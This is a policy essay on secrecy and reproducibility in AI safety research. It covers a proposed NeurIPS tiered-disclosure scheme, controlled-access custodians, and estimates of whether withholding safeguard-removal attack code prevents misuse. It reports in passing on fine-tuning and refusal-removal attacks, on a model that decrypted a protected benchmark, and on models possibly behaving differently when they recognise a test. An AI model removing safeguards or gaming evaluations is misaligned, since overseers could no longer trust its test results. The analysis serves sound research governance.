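Reviewers can't verify a team's result just by checking its reason for secrecy. Some researchers therefore accept that authors may withhold dangerous material, but want a qualified outsider to examine it in private. They think authors who can't arrange this should make narrower claims. The most detailed version of this view is *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by four computer scientists at Oxford.

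Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, unlike in most research, more important claims come with less openness. Researchers who publish an ordinary image-recognition result tend to share the code, the weights and the test set, while a company reporting that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons often publishes only a few paragraphs of prose. As evidence, they cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. They also describe Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside institutes ran their own tests, but key parts of the risk report remained redacted.

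Most of this evidence comes from company documents, which NeurIPS does not control. The proposal would help only where similar claims appear in papers submitted to the conference.

### Which claims the proposal covers

The proposed rules apply to "frontier AI safety claims", which assert something about the safety of a highly capable general-purpose model and are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. Reporting a test score does not count as making such a claim unless the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses the score to argue that a model is fit for release, has crossed a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. This distinction is hard to maintain, and the paper's own examples of safety claims include a 94% refusal rate on its own.

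A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or 10<sup>26</sup>, the one in California's SB 53. Developers could avoid a rule based only on computing power by training a small but dangerous model. The proposal therefore also covers any paper that tests whether a model of any size can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks autonomously, replicate itself, or deceive strategically. A paper that runs such a test is covered even if it reports finding no such ability.

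### What authors may claim at each tier

Authors would assign each safety claim to one of three tiers, according to who can examine the evidence.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for it, model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
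| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary and reasons for each omission | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can review the evidence | Background only |

Authors can still mention a restricted claim in the paper, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. If the paper's main result depends on such a claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues think NeurIPS should not publish it as an empirical safety paper.

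They illustrate the tiers with an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its developers claim publicly that extra training raised refusals on an open test from 71% to 94%. They also claim that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons, which they show to a panel. The panel finds this claim adequately supported but publishes three caveats. The model that judged the answers disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, the test did not let the model act as an agent with tools, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Readers who will never see the prompts can still learn where the evidence is weak. The developers' third claim, that 90 days of monitoring showed no worsening of incidents, stays in the paper as context.

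### The claim inventory and five new questions

Authors would list their safety claims in a claim inventory, giving for each one the tier they want, the artifacts a checker would need, and the main sources of uncertainty. They would also state which checkpoint they tested, whether it was running offline or in a live product, and which filters or monitoring tools were switched on. A model tested without its filters may behave quite differently from the product people use.

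Five questions would join the NeurIPS paper checklist:

| Question | What reviewers do with a poor answer |
|---|---|
| S1. Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim? | Alert the area chair if the authors wrote "no" but the paper contains one |
| S2. Which tier applies to each claim, and why? | Challenge an unjustified tier |
| S3. Have the authors provided the prompts, judge instructions, scoring rules and model version under that tier? | Treat the claim as unsupported if there is no good reason for a "no" |
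| S4. What exactly did the authors test? | Ask for a revision |
| S5. Do all numerical safety claims come with a measure of uncertainty? | Recommend a revision |

Only authors who answer "yes" to S1 would have to complete the rest. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that S1 takes minutes and a full inventory takes several hours.

The existing checklist has a single question for the whole paper about whether authors share data and code. An inventory would let authors support one figure with public evidence and another with confidential evidence, and readers could see which was which. S3 also covers judge instructions and model versions, which are usually safe to publish but easy to forget when authors are worried about attack code.

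### The confidential panel and the sanctions

NeurIPS would introduce the rules over three years. In the first year it would add only the inventory and the questions, and ordinary reviewers would check them. Authors could request the controlled tier that year, but without a panel they would presumably have to find an approved outside auditor themselves.

In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential artifacts for at most five papers. Government AI safety institutes, specialist evaluators such as METR and trusted university laboratories would host the reviews on secure computers. The conference would choose a host by subject, so claims about biological weapons would go to an institute with biologists. Panel members could not make local copies, and the host would log their access. The host would know who the authors were, but the panel would not.

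The panel would write a public statement of 200 to 500 words, published in the paper. It would meet during the review period, early enough to affect acceptance, whereas USENIX Security's confidential artifact check comes after the decision. A single expert could replace the panel for material that is confidential but not hazardous, such as a company's private testing software.

From the third year, each accepted paper would carry the label "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who justified their tier badly would first have to revise the justification. If the panel decided that withheld material was safe to publish and the authors still refused to release it, the area chair would weaken the claim in the summary and the paper would get the "Restricted Claim" label. NeurIPS would reject papers whose authors had requested confidential review in bad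 faith, and could refer the worst cases to its code-of-conduct process.

### How far the rules reach a small study

Few academic studies of open-weight models come near the computing threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, would have taken about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 1/400 of the EU's figure. Frontier-7B is presumably about as small, so Vishwarupe and colleagues clearly intend their rules to cover small models that researchers test for dangerous abilities.

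*Deep Ignorance* would probably qualify on those grounds, because it measured knowledge related to biological threats and presented data filtering as a safeguard. *Willing but Unable* probably would not, because adding a common flaw to a program falls far short of an autonomous cyberattack, and the paper drew no conclusion about whether anyone should release a model.

The university study in which retraining raised an attack success rate from 4% to 62% is harder to classify. If some of its 500 prompts are requests for help with weapons, a reviewer might call it a test of weapons assistance. The team could reply that it measured whether the model answers, not whether the answers would help anyone. The team also claims that a safeguard fails, while the definition mainly covers claims that a model is safe. The developer's original claim that the safeguard survives further training fits the definition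 much better, but developers often publish such claims on their own websites.

Narrowing a claim also works better for reassurances than for warnings. If a developer lets nobody check that its safeguard works, readers can sensibly treat the safeguard as unproven. But readers who discount a university team's warning that the safeguard fails, because the team lets nobody check it, may go on relying on something broken. The proposal treats both kinds of claim alike, and explicitly covers claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold as well as claims that it has not.

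Withholding code is less of an obstacle to verification when a model's weights are open, because anyone can download the model and try to break the safeguard independently. One success confirms a paper's warning that the safeguard can be broken. It is harder to confirm a claim that the safeguard holds, since a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

### The invented study under the three tiers

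Suppose the team voluntarily adopts the proposal and withholds the training code, training data, modified checkpoint and raw outputs, as it did in its NeurIPS submission. Suppose it also ran an extra test with material it won't show anyone.

| Claim | Tier | What the team can write |
|---|---|---|
| The original model answers 4% of the prompts harmfully | Public, or very nearly | The claim as it stands |
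| After retraining, the figure is 62% | Controlled, if outside reviewers can examine the withheld items | The figure for this checkpoint and these settings, with the reviewers' caveats |
| The extra test gave a similar result | Restricted | A mention as background, with no conclusion drawn from it |
| No version of this safeguard can survive retraining | None | Nothing, because one experiment can't show this even with every file public |

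If the team refused to show the checkpoint to anyone, the 62% figure would drop to the restricted tier, leaving the paper without its main result. The team has little excuse for refusing, because reviewers could run the checkpoint on a secure machine without taking a copy.

Finding reviewers may be harder. If more than five papers a year needed the panel, NeurIPS would reserve full reviews for claims with the greatest expected effect on policy and send the rest to a single panel member or a partner institute. A modest study of one open-weight model would be a low priority for full review, so its authors need to know what other controlled access is available.

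| Form of access | Who decides | What an outsider gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the author | The author, usually without published criteria | Whatever the author sends | No reply, or lost files |
| Gated repository | The author, or an automatic form | A copy | The recipient can pass it on |
| Third-party custodian | A committee with stated criteria | A copy, under a signed agreement | Somebody must pay for it indefinitely |
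| Review by a trusted institute | The institute's own experts | A published verdict, without the files | Few places, and readers must trust the institute |

### Writing to the author

The simplest way to control access is to have interested researchers send an email. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, describe an attack that makes software search tools rank irrelevant code highly. They withheld the attack code to reduce the risk of misuse and invited researchers who want to reproduce or extend the work to contact the first author. They don't say who qualifies, what an applicant would receive, or how long a reply might take.

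Other fields have tested this kind of offer, with poor results. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports that when Gabelica and colleagues (2022) wrote to researchers who had published in BioMed Central journals, 86% of their requests went unanswered. Its own requests to authors in *PNAS* and the *Nature* family of journals did better, and 54% of those authors responded, though a response may still be a refusal.

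Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 researchers who had promised in clinical papers to share their data on request. Of these, 137 replied, and 43 said they were able and willing to share. The abstract reports this as 31%, which is the share of those who replied, but it is only 10% of everyone asked. Archer and colleagues did not request the data itself, so the number who would have shared it may be lower.

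A small test in surgery had worse results. Of the 130 trials examined in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, five offered data on request, but the researchers could not reach any of those five research teams. They obtained data from only four of the 130 trials. *Care to share?*, an experiment on code sharing in the social sciences, reports that most earlier studies of data and code requests found sharing rates between 20% and 45%, and that even the highest rates were below 60%.

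Much of this is probably neglect rather than secrecy. For *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, researchers asked for the data behind 102 papers and received 33 sets. Another 44 requests drew replies that the data couldn't be provided, mostly because they no longer existed. In neuroimaging, *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* found that 52% of requests got a reply and 29% produced something useful. Replies were less likely when the request went to the address printed in the paper, and when the person asking did not know the author.

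These studies mostly concern harmless data. Researchers who write attack code might answer requests more conscientiously because they have thought about who should have it, but they also have a better reason to refuse. An outsider who gets no answer can't tell whether the author judged the request too risky, changed jobs or lost the file. Offering to share code on request therefore does little to justify a stronger claim unless the authors also say who qualifies and who will answer requests after they have moved to other work.

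### Gated repositories and substitute questions

A repository preserves a file after its authors move on, but repositories differ widely in how they control access. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used a form that shows people the terms of use and records who accepted them, but approves everyone automatically. FITBIR's *Access Data*, the instructions for a US government database of brain-injury research, describes a much stricter process in which a committee takes about ten working days to approve a request and approval lasts a year. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* distinguishes seven levels of access to research data about people, each with more requirements than the one before. A paper that promises "gated access" should therefore state what checks a request must pass.

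Authors can sometimes avoid restricting access to their test by publishing a harmless substitute. The WMDP questions, for example, are mostly harmless substitutes for questions about dangerous knowledge, and anyone can run them on any open-weight model.

In the proposed framework, substitutes of this kind can satisfy the public tier, but they support a narrower claim. A low WMDP score shows that a model lacks related knowledge, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model also lacks the dangerous knowledge. The benefit is that outsiders can check the questions for flaws, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they found the longest-answer shortcut.

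The hypothetical team could likewise write milder versions of its most dangerous prompts, publish them, and report scores on both sets. Readers could rerun the mild set on the original model, but they would have to trust the team's claim that the model responds similarly to both sets.

### A custodian for dangerous biology data

The fullest example of a third-party custodian comes from biology. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* known as *The Paraphrase Project*. They had found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that they often evaded the software DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. The team worked with the manufacturers in confidence and announced the problem only after updated software was available.

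On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the main screening systems had a patch within two weeks, but that the team then spent one and a half to two years working out how to release the findings. Some of the experts it consulted wanted to publish everything, while others wanted to withhold details that might help an attacker. When the team submitted the paper with explanations of what it had left out, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details.

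The solution was to hand the material to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Alexanian, who works there, explained that the authors asked of each item whether publishing it would make harm easier than it already was with public tools. They ended up publishing much more than in their first draft of December 2024, and sorted the remainder by risk:

- the redesigned protein sequences
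- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code for the whole process

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access. Applicants who are refused will receive the reasons and can contest them. The arrangement also provides for making material public once the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to run the service permanently.

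This avoids most of the problems with writing to the author. Access doesn't depend on one person's mood or on whether they answer email, and the files should remain available after the people who made them retire. The same team later tested four screening programs on short fragments of the redesigned sequences in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes. The supplementary data are again available only through IBBIS.

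A custodian would also work for a modified checkpoint. Approved researchers could rerun the invented team's 500 prompts and look for errors that a short panel review might miss. They could also return with new questions years later, whereas a panel examines the evidence only once. But a custodian gives out copies, so for the most dangerous material, a review on the institute's own machines is safer.

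### Who pays, who reviews and who gets in

Controlled access costs money long after a project's funding ends. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that someone has to maintain such a system and that academics get little career credit for it. Microsoft's researchers could arrange an endowment, which few university teams can do. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of experts' time, and expect the host institutes to pay for the secure computers and perhaps the fees. They consider this comparable to what the existing NeurIPS ethics review requires. That may be true for five papers, but the workload and expense will rise with the number of authors who prefer confidential review to publishing.

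Another objection is that the reviewers may be too close to the companies they review. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and many of them have worked with the large developers. To address this, the proposal includes three-year terms and strict conflict-of-interest rules. Academic members cannot have received funding from a leading AI company in the previous two years, and members must step aside from a review if they have written a paper with one of the authors in the previous five years. Company researchers could advise but not vote. These rules would make the panel more independent, but they would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers, and those left may know less about how the newest models work.

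Every form of access that gives people copies can leak, as Meta's gated release of LLaMA did. A signed agreement deters people with a career to lose, but it can't retrieve a leaked file. Technical locks can also fail. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host mentions a report by Anthropic that one of its models had decrypted a protected benchmark. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk and rely on secure rooms and access logs to reduce it. For a checkpoint, controlled access should be compared with publication, which gives everyone the file on the first day.

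Controlled access can also favour insiders. Neuroimaging authors responded more readily to people they knew, and a committee that looks for a recognised institution may turn away independent researchers, like those who founded EleutherAI. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews with more than 20 experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The report's two main principles are fair access and matching the strictness of controls to the risk. IBBIS tries to make access fair by accepting a good explanation from applicants who have no institution. Giving written reasons for each refusal also helps, because rejected applicants can publish them and other researchers can judge whether the refusal was fair.

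### Whether companies would go elsewhere

A company that dislikes the rules can publish on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks, and that regulators notice the difference. They add that many companies already combine public reports with private access for outside evaluators, so the rules would mostly standardize existing practice. They also argue that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim.

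The reply applies to companies that want peer reviewers' approval. But OpenAI didn't need a conference to release gpt-oss, and Moonshot published its hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a company blog. University researchers have fewer alternatives, because their careers depend on conference papers. The rules could therefore place the greatest burden on the people who test companies' safety claims, while the companies keep making those claims elsewhere. NeurIPS could reduce this imbalance by giving small outside teams priority for the panel's five places, since a company can more easily pay for an independent audit.

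## Does withholding code prevent misuse?

Advocates of publication, withholding and controlled access disagree first about how many people an author stops from misusing a model by keeping code private. If the number is close to zero, authors who withhold code make their work harder to check for almost no benefit. Researchers have worked out how to think about this number, but they have little data for estimating it.

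### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. The steps are based on threat modelling in computer security and were written for releases of model weights, but they also work for code. The right-hand column applies them to the invented university team.

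| Step | Question | The team's training code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse it, how, and with what resources? | People who can program and rent a computer, and who want a model that answers harmful requests |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm is possible without the release? | Thousands of models without safeguards are already public |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Websites can delete modified models, and the police can pursue crimes committed with them |
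| 4. Marginal risk | What does the release add? | A lot if the code defeats a safeguard that public tools can't; otherwise some saved time |
| 5. New defences | How easily could others respond? | The developer can strengthen the next model, but can't fix copies already downloaded |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | How soon someone else will publish similar code |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of how people might misuse open models, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six skipped or only partly covered some steps in the analysis. They add that these gaps don't make the six studies wrong, but do leave them insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger. The gaps also help explain why the debate kept returning to the same arguments. One researcher could show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens,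 and another could reply that the same information is on the internet.

In their two examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools for finding security flaws, and defenders could use the new ones too. Making fake sexual images in Photoshop takes skill, but once somebody has fine-tuned an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts can use it easily. They made the low estimate for security flaws in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have since become far better at exploiting flaws, so anyone relying on that estimate should redo it.

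### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Attack code can also help defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which side gains more. An attacker gains from a publication only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can apply it. The same is true of a defender, but a defender also needs an effective fix that reaches the people at risk.

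Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" except replacing the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend than software, because its misuse often exploits social habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the other benefits of open science.

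Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so published attack code helps defenders mainly when they build the next model. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that large technology companies need such help, because these companies employ enough researchers to make the same discoveries themselves. But few open-weight developers report any test of harmful retraining, so some might well learn from an outsider's code.

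The attackers who gain most from published research are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. The zone depends on what is released. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can reconstruct it from the paper, while trained weights mainly help people who can't afford the training.

### A model with invented numbers

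Suppose 1,000 people want to use a certain model for harm, and a safety team is deciding whether to publish its attack code. All the numbers here are invented. Of these people, 800 already have public tools that work just as well, and another 120 can rebuild the code from the paper. Withholding the code stops the remaining 80.

people stopped = N × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

N is the number of would-be misusers, a is the share who already have equally good tools, and r is the share of the rest who can rebuild the code. The table shows how many would-be misusers are stopped by withholding the code, for different values of a and r.

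| Already have public tools (a) | 20% of the rest can rebuild | 60% can rebuild | 90% can rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 40 | 20 | 5 |

Two people can therefore agree on the method and still differ by a factor of 80.

The formula assumes that everyone could use the code if the team published it. If 50 of the 200 people without tools couldn't run it, withholding would make no difference to them, and the number stopped would fall from 80 to 30.

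Nearly anyone can run a finished checkpoint, so those 50 people count again. Making one is also harder than rebuilding the code, because it requires harmful training data and computing power. If only 30% of the 200 people can make one, withholding the checkpoint stops the other 140.

The result then depends mostly on which other checkpoints are public. If the model is new and only 20% of the 1,000 can get something equally capable, withholding the code stops 560 people. If other people have already posted equally good modified copies and 98% can get one, it stops 14.

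A count of people also doesn't measure how much harm each would do or how long withholding stops them. If the most dangerous 1% cause nearly all the harm, as EleutherAI expected, the benefit of withholding depends on whether those ten people are among the 80. The 80 may also find another route later.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to including the first share. They think authors should ignore whether others have published similar work or soon will, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Without that share, the estimate is 400 people instead of 80. This objection is serious because the public tools exist partly because earlier authors each reasoned that releasing one more would add little. But a stricter policy today can't recall those tools, so a team that withholds code for a familiar type of attack still stops only 80 people. Their rule makes more sense for a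 new type of attack, for which there are no public tools yet.

### How many people already have public tools?

The thousands of modified models on Hugging Face suggest that the first share is high for small, popular models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that 41% of the repositories it found hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on an ordinary gaming computer or laptop. Other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times in more convenient formats, so deleting the original rarely removes the model. After one account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, copies remained elsewhere.

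*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the "uncensored" models it studied were also on five other hosting platforms. It also found 32 listings related to such models in three underground forums. Experienced users in those forums gave newcomers instructions and scripts, which makes withholding code less effective.

The download figures need more caution. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted roughly 179 million downloads, but more than 19 million of those were of one model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Its developer had released it without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Many people probably downloaded it as a starting point for ordinary projects.

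Neither study measures the share in the model, because there is no list of would-be misusers to survey. The share must vary with what the misuser wants. A small modified model is good enough for writing insulting jokes or a crude phishing email, so the share for those uses is probably near 100%. But if the misuser needs the most capable open-weight model, thousands of weaker ones are no substitute. If the invented team is the first to defeat a new safeguard on such a model, the share for that purpose could be close to zero.

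### How well can AI agents rebuild a paper without its code?

Until recently, rebuilding withheld code required an expert, and even experts often failed. In one long-running effort, Raff (2019) reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using their original code. AI agents can write and run programs on their own for hours, so they could now do this work for people who lack the skill.

In PaperBench, a 2025 test, agents tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and earned marks for each part they got right. The best agent scored 27%, while human experts scored 41%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

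*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) used a stricter standard on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Agents had to reproduce one chosen number from each paper within a set tolerance. The best agent managed this for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, and for 27% of those that lacked only the weights. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%, or 5 of 33. The groups contain different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole gap.

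The 15% probably understates what a determined person could do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents, none among the strongest available, and gave each agent one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. Someone intent on misuse could pay for a better agent and keep trying.

Stronger agents still struggle outside machine learning. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) tested ten agent set-ups, some running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. The best set-up fully reproduced 14% of them, and there were 71 tasks that no set-up fully reproduced. But the highest average mark, with credit for partial success, was 59%.

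An imperfect reconstruction of an attack is more useful to someone who wants to misuse a model than to a scientist checking the result. Suppose a paper withholds the code for an attack that makes a model give harmful answers to 62% of prompts, and an agent's reconstruction reaches only 45%. The misuser still has a model that complies almost half the time, while the scientist can't tell whether the paper or the reconstruction is wrong.

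Publishing a repository without its dangerous part may offer little protection. Researchers at Berkeley deleted only the code for the main contribution from the repositories of 48 computer-science papers and asked agents to write a better version. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original in 28 cases, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. Filling one gap in working software is evidently much easier for agents than starting from a paper alone.

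The test that most closely resembles deliberately withholding code comes from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to rebuild selected functions of three AI tools for biology. The agents had no internet access and worked for up to 12 hours on one GPU. They received each tool's training data and either the full paper or only the abstract.

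The developers of one molecule-design tool have never released its code. All four agents matched the tool's published score or came within about 1% of it on average, but the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and it was hard to score badly. The strongest agent's version of the second tool did better than the released version on the only measure tested. No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. The average cost per attempt ranged from $13 to $31.

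Leaving details out of the paper would have made little difference. On the second tool, agents with the full text averaged 92% of the released version's score, and agents with only the abstract averaged 85%. There was no such drop on the closed tool. The agents may have remembered some of the missing details from training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on the second tool, whose code is public, but in only 3 of 24 on the closed one.

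They conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over what a tool can do. The same problem affects controlled access. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that safeguards against misuse of a closed tool may fail if outsiders can rebuild it from public information.

A misuser who wanted to repeat the invented team's work would have less to work with than these agents did, because the team also withholds its harmful training data. Withholding data may therefore protect against misuse more than withholding code does, but it doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an agent that rebuilt a deliberately withheld dataset, although they judged the actual risk of misuse most likely low.

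Companies that host agents can train them to refuse such work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave out Claude Fable 5 because it refused their tasks. But two of their four agents ran on open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, which people can run without a provider's supervision. On the second tool, the best attempt with Kimi K3 reached 98% of the released version's score. Agents for this work don't have to be large, either. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to replicate papers, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held out of its training.

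None of these scores can directly replace the 60% in the model, because the benchmarks mostly report a share of papers and the 60% is a share of people. If an agent can rebuild an attack for $30, nearly everyone willing to pay can have it, and the share for that paper approaches 100%. If no agent can, the share is limited to the few people with enough expertise to rebuild it themselves. An average score of 15% could be a mixture of these two cases. Agents also help unskilled people run published code, so they increase both the number of people a release would help and the number who don't need one.

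An author deciding whether to release code needs an estimate for that particular paper. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a paper and scores how completely others could reconstruct the work from the text alone. Its verdicts were right 61% of the time on three sets of papers, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to release something dangerous. A team could learn more by giving its draft to a capable agent on a secure machine and seeing whether the agent can build a working attack from it.

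None of these benchmarks were designed to measure how well agents rebuild code that removes safeguards. That task may be easier than most of those tested, because someone trying to misuse a model can immediately see whether the modified version complies with harmful requests.

### What happened when an easy tool appeared

The best evidence that ready-made tools matter comes from a free program, released in late 2025, that removes a model's refusals with a single command. People already knew how to do this, but they had to understand how the model worked inside. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, people published about 89 original modified models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

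This suggests that releasing code can add risk even after a technique is public. Many people who could have learned the technique did not use it until somebody packaged it as a tool. In the model's terms, the share of people who could rebuild the tool was much lower than the share who could use it.

The program does not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that proportion held throughout the period after its release, about 155 models a month came from other or unidentified methods, still well above 89. Interest in modified models was probably growing anyway, and without the new program, some of its users would have used an older one.

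More models did not clearly lead to more misuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also counted applications on GitHub that use such models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the program appeared. The study links the growth to easier ways of installing and running models. If that is right, a shortage of modified models was not limiting these applications, and one fewer model would have made little difference.

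### Has anyone traced misuse to published research code?

None of the studies discussed here traces a crime or an attack to code published with a safety paper, but they do document misuse of open models more generally. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents of people using open image models to make sexual images of others without consent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classified 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. An AI model assigned these labels, and no human checked a sample. The classification also doesn't show whether anyone was harmed by these applications.

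Research ideas reach the people who modify models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a common way of removing refusals that grew out of a published finding about how models refuse. It doesn't say whether the people who first applied the idea used the researchers' code or wrote their own. If they wrote their own, only withholding the finding could have delayed them, because they didn't need the code.

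The lack of misuse cases traced to published code is weak evidence that publishing it is harmless, because nobody records what people do with a downloaded model and criminals have no reason to disclose whose code they used. It is equally weak evidence that withholding code prevents misuse, since nobody can identify an attack that failed because the code was unavailable.

### What would settle the question

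Researchers could test whether withholding code prevents misuse by pairing safety papers that describe similar attacks on equally capable models. They would publish one paper's code immediately and the other's a year later, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. During that year, they would count each model's modified versions, downloads, applications, and mentions in underground forums. If the counts were about the same for both models in most pairs, withholding the code would have achieved little.

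In an experiment that randomly chose which of two paired attacks to publish, each attack would have to fail on the other's target model. Otherwise, people would use the published attack on both models. Researchers would also need to know which code people had used. Many who post modified models name their tool, but 21% of the originals in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gave no sign of the technique. No responsible team would decide by coin flip whether to publish its most dangerous code, so the experiment could cover only fairly harmless artifacts. Its result might not hold for the ones that worry people most.

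Researchers could make a simpler comparison if the easy-to-use program worked on some families of models before others. They could check whether the number of modified versions rose first in the families it supported. A rise in all families at the same time would suggest growing demand instead.

The share of people who can rebuild withheld code is easier to study. An institute that holds the code in confidence could have AI agents try to rebuild it from the published paper alone, test whether the resulting attack works, and repeat this every few months. At the prices in *ReproBAIT*, a dozen attempts would cost a few hundred dollars. Once cheap agents succeed regularly, researchers have little reason left to keep the code private.

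Neither approach would provide much evidence about rare disasters. A release affects downloads within weeks, but attacks with biological weapons are so rare that none might follow even hundreds of matched releases. For those cases, authors will still have to judge who could misuse a file and how.

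## What can others no longer check?

When researchers withhold an artifact, outsiders can usually still check some of the study. The harm to science depends on which mistakes the lost checks would have caught.

### Four levels of checking

Researchers can check a published result in four main ways, and each needs different artifacts.

| Check | What the authors must share | Mistakes it can expose |
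|---|---|---|
| Recompute the statistics | The score for each prompt | Wrong averages, or error margins that are too narrow |
| Rerun the code | Code, data, settings and any checkpoints | Bugs, and overlap between training and test data |
| Rebuild from the text | A complete description | Results that depend on a detail the paper leaves out |
| Test on new data | The checkpoint, or the working attack | Claims that hold only on the authors' own test |

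Rerunning the original code is a reproduction, and rebuilding the work from the paper's text is a replication. Testing on new data falls between the two, because the checker uses the original model or attack with a different test.

A study can pass one check and still be wrong. If a judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones, recomputing the average from the judge's scores would give the same wrong number. Rerunning the code would usually repeat the mistake, but a checker who also read the answers could notice it.

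Outsiders can't rerun the hypothetical university team's retraining or read the 310 answers that the judge classified as harmful. They can still recompute both attack success rates, 4% and 62%, because the team published the score for each prompt. They can also try to rebuild the attack.

Withholding a checkpoint is a bigger obstacle to outside checks when the paper proposes a defence, because a new safeguard exists only in the modified model. If its developers don't release that model, nobody else can test the safeguard by attacking it.

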